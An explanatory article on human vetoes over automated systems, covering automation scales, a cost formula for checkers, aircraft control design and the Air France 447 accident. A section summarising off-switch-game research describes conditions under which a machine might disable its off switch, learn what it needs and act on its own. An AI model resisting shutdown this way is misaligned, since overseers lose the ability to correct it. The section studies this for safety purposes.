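# Human-in-the-loop control and the value of a veto in aircraft, weapons and vehicles

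## The argument and the terms it uses

Human-in-the-loop control means that a machine acts only after a person has approved the action. It is the strictest of several ways to control machines that can act by themselves, and it comes up in the design of aircraft, weapons, road vehicles and industrial plant. Much of the debate about it concerns the veto, in which a person stops an action that would otherwise go ahead.

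People also hold vetoes over one another, though they mostly don't call them that. A co-pilot who sees the captain reach for the wrong lever can speak up or catch the captain's hand. A passenger can shout at a driver who hasn't seen a cyclist. Both checks depend on the person acting having to move or speak while somebody else is close enough to notice. One argument about automation is that machines that can act without a person moving or speaking remove this check, often without anyone having decided to give it up.

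### The argument step by step

1. A person who acts by hand or voice does something that others can see or hear.
2. The movement or the sentence takes time, and some of that time passes before the effect.
3. Many such actions go through other people on the way, as when an order needs somebody to carry it out.
4. Each of these features gives somebody an opening to object, refuse or step in.
5. An interface that needs no hand and no voice removes the visible sign, the delay and the people in between, all at once.
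6. Unless designers put something in their place, other people can no longer stop the action.

The argument has no known founder. It draws on several fields, and some of the writers who supply its parts see a benefit in what counts as a loss in the argument. One is Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge. She points out on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that a soldier who has perceived a threat still has to reach for a weapon, shout a warning or work a control. A brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns brain signals into commands for a machine, could cut milliseconds or even seconds from that delay. Gielas sees this as a benefit because it may help the soldier survive. In the argument, it is a loss because a comrade would have needed that time to shout "stop".

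The visible sign has a similar history. *Older Adults and Brain-Computer Interface* (2021) reports workshops in which participants compared a headband that reads brain signals with a voice assistant. They liked the idea of giving commands without alerting or disturbing people nearby. The study also identifies a risk that the headband might send a command while the user is only thinking a task over, because the user no longer has the natural chance to check a command that comes with having to say it aloud. It is reasonable to infer that a neighbour who would have overheard the command also loses a chance to check it, but the study discusses only the user's own check, and the workshops did not test the wider inference.

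Step 5 is the weakest, because a designer who removes the steering wheel can still keep other means of stopping the car. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats automation and human control as separate quantities and urges designers to seek high levels of both. If designers can achieve both, the argument shows that manual controls need a replacement, but not whether the replacement will work as well.

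### Three machines and two losses

The argument applies to machines that take commands from brain signals, weapons that select their own targets, and vehicles without controls. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) summarises the driving automation scale of SAE International, a standards body, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At an intermediate level, the car does all the driving in defined situations and returns control to the driver when it needs help. The driver then needs controls to use, which a vehicle built without a steering wheel or pedals does not have.

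Discussions of these machines often treat two different losses as one. When a person acts through a brain-computer interface (BCI), other people lose their veto over that person. With the weapon and the vehicle, no person is acting at the critical moment, and people lose their veto over the machine.

The remedies also differ. A stop button protects a BCI user against a misread signal but doesn't help colleagues see the command. A lamp that lit up before the machine acted would help them, provided they also had time and a way to stop it. Shouting works on a driver but not on a car that cannot detect it. A brain-controlled weapon would involve both losses, since comrades could not see the command and the decoding software might misread the signal. Gielas notes that after an accidental killing, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the soldier's intention, a malfunction or a decoding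 error.

### Approval, veto and the time between

A self-parking car illustrates the main terms. The example comes from Herrmann (2026), *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, which uses a partly different vocabulary. The driver picks a space and starts the manoeuvre. This is approval, which is consent without which an action does not start. She then sees a group of preschool children coming and halts the car until they have passed, which is a veto. Later she notices that the wheels are about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, and she takes over the steering. This is an override, which means taking control from a person or a machine by physical or technical means.

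A challenge is a spoken objection to what another person is doing or about to do. If a friend on the pavement had called out to her as she was about to start, that would have been a challenge, and it would have had no effect unless she listened. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of an action and the last moment at which it can be stopped. In the collision with the tree, the window opens when the car is visibly heading toward it and closes when braking can no longer prevent the impact.

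Herrmann's term "intervention" is broader than "veto". It covers any temporary change to what an automated process does, including a changed setting that makes the car turn earlier just this once. He contrasts it with an emergency stop, which ends the process. He also applies the idea to slower decisions, such as an AI system's order for a replacement pump, where a manager may have plenty of time to check whether the old pump is failing.

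Human control of weapons is usually described in terms of a loop. An opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, gives the standard definitions. With a human in the loop, a system applies force only when a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system selects targets and applies force without authorisation, while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects targets and applies force without authorisation, supervision or intervention. In the terms above, a person in the loop holds an approval and a person on the loop holds a veto.

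The labels don't account for how much time the operator has. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) imagines a weapon whose operator helps frame the initial selection of targets. The weapon then chooses the specific target and leaves her very little time to veto the engagement. She is on the loop by definition, but the paper asks whether she controls anything, and adds that her opponent may have a weapon that doesn't wait for a human decision.

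Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, offer a way to answer it. The two researchers, from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, set out six dimensions of human control, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- time to decide and act
- an accurate understanding of the situation
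- an understanding of the state of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do

An operator who scores close to zero on any of the middle four has what diplomats at the United Nations call nominal human control. The operator is there mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame, and cannot affect the result in an informed way. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, make a similar demand, which they call meaningful human control. They trace the phrase to debates on autonomous weapons, but to no definitive originator. They argue that in decisions affecting life and safety, people must remain able to reject or change a machine's output, and that the rejection must take effect.

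### Ten levels, and what silence means

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a finer scale than the loop terms provide. At the time, people tended to describe a system as either automated or not. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects, set out ten levels instead. The wording below follows later versions of the scale, which most writers now use. The right-hand column is an addition.

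| Level | What the computer does | If the person does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers many ways to act | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Ranks or narrows down those ways | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
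| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action has already happened |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in the default, meaning what happens when no answer comes, though the same person may sit at the same screen with the same information and the same two buttons. People fail to answer because they are looking elsewhere, an enemy has jammed the link, they do not understand the display, or time has run out. Any of these failures blocks the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

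In a hypothetical case, a machine proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, to a supervisor who always judges correctly but answers in time only 90% of the time. At level 5, no wrong actions happen, but 98 right ones don't start because the supervisor didn't answer in time. At level 6, all 980 right actions happen, but so do two wrong ones. Which result is better depends on how much harm a missed action does. Missing about a hundred reminders would matter little, but missing that many interceptions of incoming drones could be a catastrophe.

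SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, reproduces the scale for air traffic controllers and places the decision aids then reaching their workstations at levels 2 to 5. At all of these levels, a person must approve an action before the system carries it out.

Designers can also choose what a system does by default when its operator does not respond. Robohub, a robotics news site, quotes Happee, a researcher on the EU-funded HFAuto project, on drivers who do not respond when a car asks them to take back control. His team was close to concluding that the car must always be able to resolve the situation by itself. If it detects that the driver is unfit to drive, it can stop in the safety lane. This default, which is neither the planned action nor inaction, works where a safe state exists, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent place to stop.

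*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* objects that the scale's single dimension makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. It cites a refinement that splits any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. A machine may be highly automated at the first two stages and still require a person at the last. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the driving automation levels in US regulation, quotes the SAE standard's statement that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. A level therefore does not measure how many seconds a driver has to intervene, or whether the driver would use them.

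### Who can hold a veto

The actor often has the first chance to stop an action, because people can notice their own slips before anything visible has happened. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) proposes a veto of this sort, a switch that would let users halt their own speech device. A veto held by the actor offers no protection if the actor means harm or is mistaken and certain.

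A peer, such as a second pilot or the holder of a second launch key, sees nearly as much as the actor and owes no obedience. But peers are prone to shared error, a mistake that actor and checker can both make because they have the same information or training, or are under the same pressure. Superiors have the authority to stop almost anything below them, but they are often further away and hear of it late. Subordinates tend to be closer but have less authority. They may sit beside the actor and still stay quiet because of the authority gradient, the difference in rank or standing that makes a junior slow to contradict a senior.

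Outsiders, such as air traffic controllers, passengers and people in the street, may know something the actor does not, but they usually have no control to operate. They can still influence the machine crudely by triggering its sensors. In Herrmann's parking example, the driver could stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle and the car turns sooner. A passer-by could do the same, at some risk.

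Brain control leaves the actor's veto more or less intact but weakens everyone else's. The occupants of a car without controls have no more of a veto than people outside it.

### The case against the veto

People are slow and often wrong, so giving them a veto can lead to deaths. The Cipher Brief gives the example of Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. It argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval can lead to more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under rules set beforehand. This argument is based on speed and numbers and has no measured comparison to support it, but it is hard to fault when there is less time than a person needs to react. A supervisor who reacts in time may still issue a false veto, which stops a correct action.

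Sometimes the person at the controls is the danger. Taylor, Brown and Dickson consider a "Safety Net" that would assist disoriented or incapacitated fast-jet pilots, or take over the aircraft until they could resume full control. Because the system can override the pilot, letting the pilot veto it could defeat its purpose.

The objection also applies to the compromise in which the machine acts while a person watches. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do. *Automation*, a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that less active involvement may lengthen response times in an emergency and, over the long term, erode knowledge and skill. Watching may therefore make people less able to intervene, which is the reason they are there. A high volume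 of decisions makes the problem worse. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, more than one a minute around the clock. People still validate the targets, but the Cipher Brief raises the concern that exhausted analysts will rubber-stamp them. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and want to eliminate him, still expect a human to take over when conditions turn abnormal. Where jamming, speed or sheer numbers make live supervision impossible, Boardman and McNeish note that commanders can set limits beforehand on where, when and how a system may act, and fix the conditions under which it must abort. This is a form of human control, but it doesn't let anyone intervene on seeing something unexpected. The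 Cipher Brief suggests dividing the work by tempo, with human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and supervised machines handling fast defensive fire.

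## What a veto is worth: errors caught, errors caused and time

Supporters of the veto count the disasters it prevents, and critics count the good actions it blocks. A short formula puts the two on one scale. Call an action rash if somebody ought to stop it, and let p be the share of all actions that are rash. A checker stops a share d of the rash actions and wrongly stops a share f of the good ones. H is the harm a rash action does if it goes ahead, and C is the cost of a false veto. Compared with having no checker, the average gain per action is:

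p·d·H − (1 − p)·f·C

The first term is the harm prevented, and the second is the loss caused by false vetoes. The veto is worthwhile when H/C is greater than (1 − p)·f ÷ (p·d).

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is rash (p = 0.001), and that the checker stops 80% of rash actions (d = 0.8) and 2% of good ones (f = 0.02). In 100,000 actions, the checker stops 80 of the 100 rash ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. That is about 25 false vetoes for every rash action caught, so the veto is worthwhile only when H exceeds about 25 times C.

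In many everyday cases the ratio is far above 25, such as when a false veto causes a few minutes' delay and a rash action kills somebody. The ratio is much lower for an interceptor drone, because wrongly stopping an interception may let a bomb through, and C can then be as large as H. Both C and H are enormous in nuclear command, where weapons must always work when ordered and never otherwise.

This checker allows 98% of good actions, yet 96% of its vetoes are wrong because good actions are so common. People who have to obey such a checker may well start to ignore it. Catching every bad action would lower the threshold only from 25 to 20, but cutting false vetoes from 2% of good actions to 0.2% would lower it to 2.5. When bad actions are rare, reducing false vetoes usually improves a checker more than catching the last few bad actions.

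### When the checker makes the same mistake

Shared error lowers d. Suppose that in half of the rash cases, the actor and the checker have both misread the same display or believed the same wrong report. The checker stops none of these and still stops 80% of the rest, so d falls to 0.4. The false vetoes stay the same, and the threshold doubles to about 50. If the two share the error in a proportion s of the rash cases, the threshold is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). At s = 0.9, the threshold is about 250.

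Adding a second checker of the same kind is a poor remedy. If everyone's errors are independent and either checker can stop an action, the second stops 16 of the 20 rash actions that the first missed but adds 1,958 false vetoes, or about 122 for each extra catch. If both checkers share the actor's error in half of the rash cases, the second stops only 8 more rash actions and adds the same number of false vetoes, or about 245 for each extra catch.

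A less skilled checker with different information can catch more rash actions. A checker whose mistakes are independent of the actor's might stop only 50 in 100, but the skilled checker who shares half of the actor's errors stops 40.

### When the veto comes late

A veto counts only if the checker can notice the action, decide and act before the intervention window closes. Let q be the share of vetoes that arrive in time. A late veto doesn't prevent any harm, but it doesn't block a good action either, so both terms shrink:

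q·[p·d·H − (1 − p)·f·C]

If H is 100 times C, the checker in the example is worth about 0.06C per action when every veto is in time, and 0.03C when half of them are. The threshold stays at 25 because lateness makes the veto less valuable but doesn't change whether it is worth having.

That result depends on lateness affecting good and rash actions equally, but rash actions may be the faster ones. If vetoes arrive in time for 90% of good actions but only 45% of rash ones, the threshold doubles. The formula also leaves out the cost of employing a checker, which is the same whether or not the veto comes in time. If the checker costs 0.01C per action, the threshold is about 37 when every veto is in time and 50 when half are.

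Late answers do more damage under an approval rule, because each one blocks the action, whether good or rash. If 10% of answers come too late, the same checker blocks 82% of rash actions and almost 12% of good ones, and the threshold rises from 25 to about 144.

Researchers can measure q, as they have for drivers who must take back control of a car. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a similar measure for software that defends computer networks by itself: the probability that a qualified person can override an action within a set time. They would estimate it from records such as logs of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts. A high q doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time well, as one of their hypothetical scenarios illustrates. The software detects a mass renaming of files on an important server, treats it as ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part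 of an approved migration, and customers lose a service. In their illustrative audit, the case passes the time test because staff could have overridden the software quickly enough, but it fails because the software's operating limits took no account of the migration.

Haste can also make the checker less accurate, which does move the threshold. Suppose a hurried checker stops 60% of rash actions instead of 80%, and 5% of good ones instead of 2%. The threshold rises from 25 to about 83. A designer may then have to choose between a hurried checker who answers in time in 90% of cases and a careful one who does so in 50%. With these figures, the careful checker is worth more if H is below about 250 times C. Above that, the hurried one is worth more, because a missed rash action does so much harm that answering in time more often outweighs the lower accuracy.

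### Whether one objection should be enough

If several people check an action, somebody has to decide whether one objection stops it or all of them must object. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this problem for organisations that choose projects. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz asked how an organisation's structure combines those errors.

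The discussion-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), compares two structures. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it approves to a higher bureau, so a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, two firms judge independently, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other, so it needs only one approval. If a single judge accepts a given project with probability a, the hierarchy accepts it with probability a² and the polyarchy with probability a(2 − a), which is never smaller. The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

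The table applies the two structures to the invented checker, assuming errors are independent. The last column compares each rule with having no check.

| Rule | Rash actions stopped, out of 100 | Good actions stopped, out of 99,900 | Pays when H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80 | 1,998 | 25 × C |
| Two checkers, either can stop the action (hierarchy) | 96 | 3,956 | 41 × C |
| Two checkers, both must object (polyarchy) | 64 | 40 | 0.6 × C |

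Sah and Stiglitz choose between the two structures by looking only at the projects on which the judges disagree, since both structures treat the others alike. In the example, the checkers disagree about 32 of the rash actions and 3,916 of the good ones. Letting either checker stop an action is therefore better only when H exceeds about 122 times C. Below that, requiring both to object is better, even though a third of the rash actions get through.

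These figures rest on the assumption that people judge the same way however many others are checking. Later in the paper, each judge instead sets the standard that maximises expected profit. Firms in the polyarchy then become stricter, because nobody will recheck what they accept and another firm has already rejected some of the projects they see. Bureaus in the hierarchy are more lenient, because another bureau also examines any project that goes ahead. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the hierarchy no longer necessarily rejects more bad projects than the polyarchy. This suggests that a second person with a veto may make the first less careful, so that d falls for both.

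The paper also considers organisations in which a project goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. If communication is free, requiring both judges to veto a project to stop it gives the same results as the polyarchy, and requiring only one veto gives the same results as the hierarchy. But when one veto is enough, the judge who rejects a project has to tell the others, and if the message gets lost, the project goes ahead.

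The model treats the judges' errors as independent, which is an important limit for cockpits and command posts. Two pilots who trained together and read the same instruments will agree on more wrong actions than it predicts. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extend the comparison to committees and ask how large each body should be, given that every extra evaluation has a cost.

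### The off-switch game

The discussion so far has assumed that the checker's veto is secure. A capable machine might be able to disable it, so designers also need to know when a machine would have a reason to leave it alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot whose goal is to do what is best for her. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while she allows it or presses the off switch. The action is worth U to her and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot knows only its possible values and their probabilities.

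If she judges perfectly, she allows the action whenever U is positive and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average weighted by probability. Without her, the robot would act if the average value of the action was positive and switch itself off if it was negative, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring to her is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

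The value of a veto is never negative, for the same reason that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it. The value is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. Acting unchecked is worth 9 − 20 = −11 on average. A perfect veto blocks only the bad cases, which raises the average to +9. A veto that misses one bad case in five lets through 4 points of harm, so the average is +5. These values should be compared with 0 rather than −11, because the robot could also switch itself off. If the person catches fewer than 55% of the bad cases, using the robot is worse than having no robot.

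The result requires the person's decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the best choice the robot could make without her. The robot also has to be uncertain about U. If it is sure of U, waiting is optimal only when the person never makes a mistake.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem of human error with a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because it is fairly clear what the car should do and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a fault or respond to it sensibly.

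Their mathematical treatment assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The value of waiting is then:

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person reliably tells good actions from bad ones. The second term is the robot's confidence in its best guess multiplied by the chance that the person overrules it. For the toddler, only the first term is tiny.

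They mostly study a person who errs more often when less is at stake. In their model, she allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 50 in the example above, she would wrongly stop about 45% of the good cases, worth +10 each, but allow fewer than 2% of the bad ones, worth −200 each. Her veto would still be worth about +4.6. This assumption is generous, because someone who trusts a broken instrument may be just as wrong when lives are at stake.

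Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both this assumption and the bell curve. They give the person one probability of judging correctly when the action is good and another when it is bad. The value of asking her minus the value of acting alone is then exactly p·d·H − (1 − p)·f·C, where C is the average benefit of a good action. They name lack of time as one cause of human error, as in share trading that happens in milliseconds.

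A machine that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that a robot's autonomy brings an advantage only if the robot sometimes disobeys. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds in its model that when people are fallible, a robot will leave its off switch in place only if it is uncertain about what they want, though uncertainty alone isn't enough.

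Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then choose for itself. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a machine might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

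### What each side knows

In the original game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has code meant to delete some files. Only the person knows her operating system's version, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

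| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth +1 on average. The average rises to +7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, because the person can then infer from a request that the code is modern. In the best arrangement, the assistant therefore acts without consulting a perfectly rational person in half of the cases, including one in which she would have been right to refuse.

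Garber and colleagues also prove that if the person's information adds nothing to the machine's own, the machine performs just as well without ever consulting her. This is the extreme case of shared error, in which the checker knows only what the actor knows. But the proof assumes that the machine makes perfect use of its information. A co-pilot reading the same instruments as the captain can still catch a mistake, such as the captain's hand on the wrong lever.

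Giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person at first knows only whether she has version 1 or version 2, and the assistant always waits for her decision. Once she knows the full version number, the best policy is for the assistant to wait only when the code is one of the two types. The average result improves from 1 to 4/3 even though she gets fewer chances to object. How often a machine asks for permission is therefore a poor measure of how well the arrangement works.

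Requests for permission also take up people's time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models repeated decisions in which both asking and overseeing can carry a penalty. At each step the AI either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. She can use her veto to correct an action only if the AI has asked, because the model represents situations in which forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

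Overman and Bayati prove that, if the AI's and the person's incentives fit together in a particular way, a move towards autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the person. They also tested the idea in a simulated grid where the AI's fixed route crossed lava. The simulated overseer knew nothing about the goal and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The AI learned to ask for oversight near the lava, the overseer learned to provide it, and they completed the task without touching the lava. The main experiment used language models in both roles, so it provides no direct evidence about how human overseers behave.

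*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines this arrangement with private information on both sides. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed, and its sensors detect a failing bracket. The grasp is worth −840 on average, because the stack will probably fall into the aisle, but it would be worth +430 if the bracket were sound. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

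The operator would allow the grasp even if the robot asked, because she steps in only when she thinks the chance of a hazard is above about 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that predicts her answer has no reason to ask and goes ahead with the dangerous grasp. The operator is sensible and has a working veto, but d is zero for this hazard.

But if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator can infer from a request that there is a hazard she cannot see, and she stops the grasp. Tong calculates that this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than never asking, even allowing for the robot's uncertainty about her priorities. The operator can also learn over repeated rounds from what happens after each grasp and from the robot's earlier requests, though Tong analyzes this process only partially.

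## Making a pilot's action visible before it takes effect

In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments, reads checklists and works the radio. The monitoring pilot is a checker like the one in the formula above, but sits within arm's reach of the actor. Whether she catches a mistake in time depends first on how soon she can tell what her colleague is doing. She may learn this from the controls or from what he says. For a few switches, procedure also requires both pilots to agree before either moves them.

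### Linked columns and independent sticks

On Boeing airliners, and on most types designed before the late 1980s, each pilot has a control column and a linkage joins the two. If the captain pulls back to raise the nose, the first officer feels her own column move back, even if she isn't looking. A heavy aircraft takes a moment to pitch up and longer to gain height, so she can intervene as soon as the captain moves the column, before the aircraft responds.

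The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has a short sidestick on the outer side of each seat. The sticks are not connected, so when one pilot pulls, the other stick stays still, and the pulling hand is on the far side of that pilot's body. The monitoring pilot can therefore usually notice an input and respond to it only once the aircraft responds and the instruments show it. If both pilots move their sticks at once, the flight computers add the two inputs together and warn the crew, and either pilot can press a button to take priority.

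Defenders of Airbus's arrangement usually argue that a pilot can learn less from the position of a colleague's stick than from that of a column, and that both pilots can see the flight path on their displays. In normal operation, the pilot uses the stick to command a manoeuvre, and the computers hold the resulting flight path after he lets go, so the stick may be centred while the aircraft is climbing steadily. Defenders also point out that the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, and that sidesticks save weight, leave a clear view of the instruments and need no linkage that could jam.

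Some newer aircraft, such as Gulfstream's G500 business jet, have electronically linked sidesticks. Sensors measure how one pilot moves a stick, and motors move the other stick to match. This restores the cue that linked columns provide, without their bulk, but the motors and software can fail.

Comparing accident rates would not show which design is better, because aircraft with sidesticks differ from those with columns in many other ways. The debate has therefore been largely about individual accidents, especially one over the Atlantic in 2009.

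### What the second pilot of Air France 447 could perceive

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot took manual control and pulled the nose up too sharply and for too long. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

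The same fault had removed the computers' protection against stalling, which was part of the case for independent sticks. That part of the case therefore no longer applied just when the monitoring pilot most needed to know how his colleague was moving the stick.

One pilot's sidestick inputs "cannot be observed easily by the other one", according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. Darkness and cloud also made the aircraft's attitude harder to judge. The monitoring pilot had turned to the failure messages and was at first unaware of the climb. He later worked it out from the instruments, told his colleague "according to all three you're climbing", and asked him to descend.

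BEA calls these instructions imprecise, because they set no target such as an altitude or a pitch angle, but adequate for the short term. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, though not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot probably took this to mean the correction was under way, and he went back to looking for the fault. A linked stick might have helped most at this moment, because he could have felt how small the correction was.

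BEA gave the design of the sticks little weight. The remark about visibility is one sentence in a long analysis, and neither the findings nor the causes mention the design, though the causes include the monitoring pilot's late discovery that the aircraft had left its flight path. To explain the accident, BEA points to surprise, weakened task-sharing, a lack of training in manual flight at high altitude, and displays that never clearly showed the airspeed fault. In a passage on training, it attributes the unnoticed inputs to ineffective monitoring of the flight path.

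A commentator in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* goes further and treats the Airbus arrangement as a major contributor. The two readings are partly compatible, since hidden inputs are one reason the discovery came late. The recordings cannot show how much sooner a pilot with a linked stick would have made it, or whether he would have insisted on a correction. The commentator also thinks the co-pilots had no clear understanding of who was flying, but at the start the pilot flying had announced that he had the controls and his colleague had acknowledged it. The confusion came later, when the monitoring pilot briefly took priority and the other immediately took it back.

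The case for linked sticks is weaker for the period after the aircraft stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the nose, at times indicated a nose-up attitude. A monitoring pilot who felt a linked stick move back could have looked at the bars and concluded that his colleague was following them correctly.

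### Saying it aloud

Speech can reveal things that a linked column cannot, such as what a pilot intends and what he believes the automation is doing. A pilot calls out an altitude as he selects it, and the other pilot checks it. Pilots also call out changes in the mode of the autopilot or flight director, such as from climbing at a set rate to holding an altitude. The display may distinguish these modes only by a few small letters.

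On Air France 447, the flight director changed from holding the cruise altitude to following a vertical speed. Its target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute just before the long stall warning began. The crew never called out the modes. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed the flight director's bars believing that they would keep him at the cruise altitude. If either pilot had read the mode aloud, both would have had a reason to distrust the bars. The pilot flying also never said what flight path he was aiming for, so his colleague had nothing to compare with the instruments.

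Callouts also have to be heard over other sounds. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the long stall warning, an alarm sounded for 34 seconds, 31 of them without a break. It was the chord Airbus uses to warn crews that they have left their selected altitude. The alarm correctly signalled a deviation that the monitoring pilot had taken time to discover, but neither pilot silenced it. One of them pressed an illuminated button that cancelled a different alert, and the button that would have stopped the chord was right beside it, unlit. BEA concludes that the alarm saturated the cockpit with sound and affected how the crew responded.

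The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had more authority than either co-pilot and could look at the problem afresh, but he didn't identify the stall either. BEA says he certainly noticed the shaking and the nose-up attitude of about 15 degrees, and that he heard the stall warning as he approached the cockpit. The aircraft was close to the altitude it had been at when he left, so he couldn't tell from the altitude that it had climbed steeply and was now falling. He would have had to ask two frightened colleagues, and there was no time. The instruments did not directly show the angle at which the wings met the air, which was soon about 40 degrees. BEA recommended that regulators evaluate whether to require an indicator of this angle.

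Japanese railways extend the spoken check with a practice called pointing and calling. A train driver approaching a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows, and staff do the same with speed limits, doors and the timetable. Many drivers work alone, so the main purpose is to keep the person's own attention on the task. The evidence usually cited is laboratory work from the 1990s at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, in which people doing a simple button-pressing task made fewer errors when they pointed and called than when they did neither. Such experiments don't measure how often a colleague would catch an error, although a colleague can check a pointed finger and a spoken word more easily than a glance.

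### Confirming before an engine is shut down

A twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine, so an engine failure is usually survivable unless the crew shuts down the wrong one. Details differ between airlines and aircraft types, but a typical shutdown procedure runs as follows:

1. The pilot flying steadies the aircraft and climbs to a safe height. Nobody touches the engine controls.
2. The monitoring pilot reads the engine instruments and says which engine has failed and how. The pilot flying checks and agrees.
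3. One pilot puts a hand on the power lever of the failed engine and names the engine, without moving the lever. The other looks at the hand and confirms.
4. The first pilot pulls the lever back to idle, and both watch what happens. If they have chosen the wrong engine, the aircraft loses thrust and they can push the lever forward again.
5. They repeat the touching, naming and confirming for the control that cuts off the fuel, and only then move it.

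The procedure deliberately slows the action down. Each pause opens an intervention window, and step 4 tests the diagnosis while the mistake is still easy to undo. The procedure requires the monitoring pilot's approval before anything moves, but the lever can physically move without it. If her colleague doesn't wait for her to confirm, she has only a veto, which she must use in the time it takes him to move his hand.

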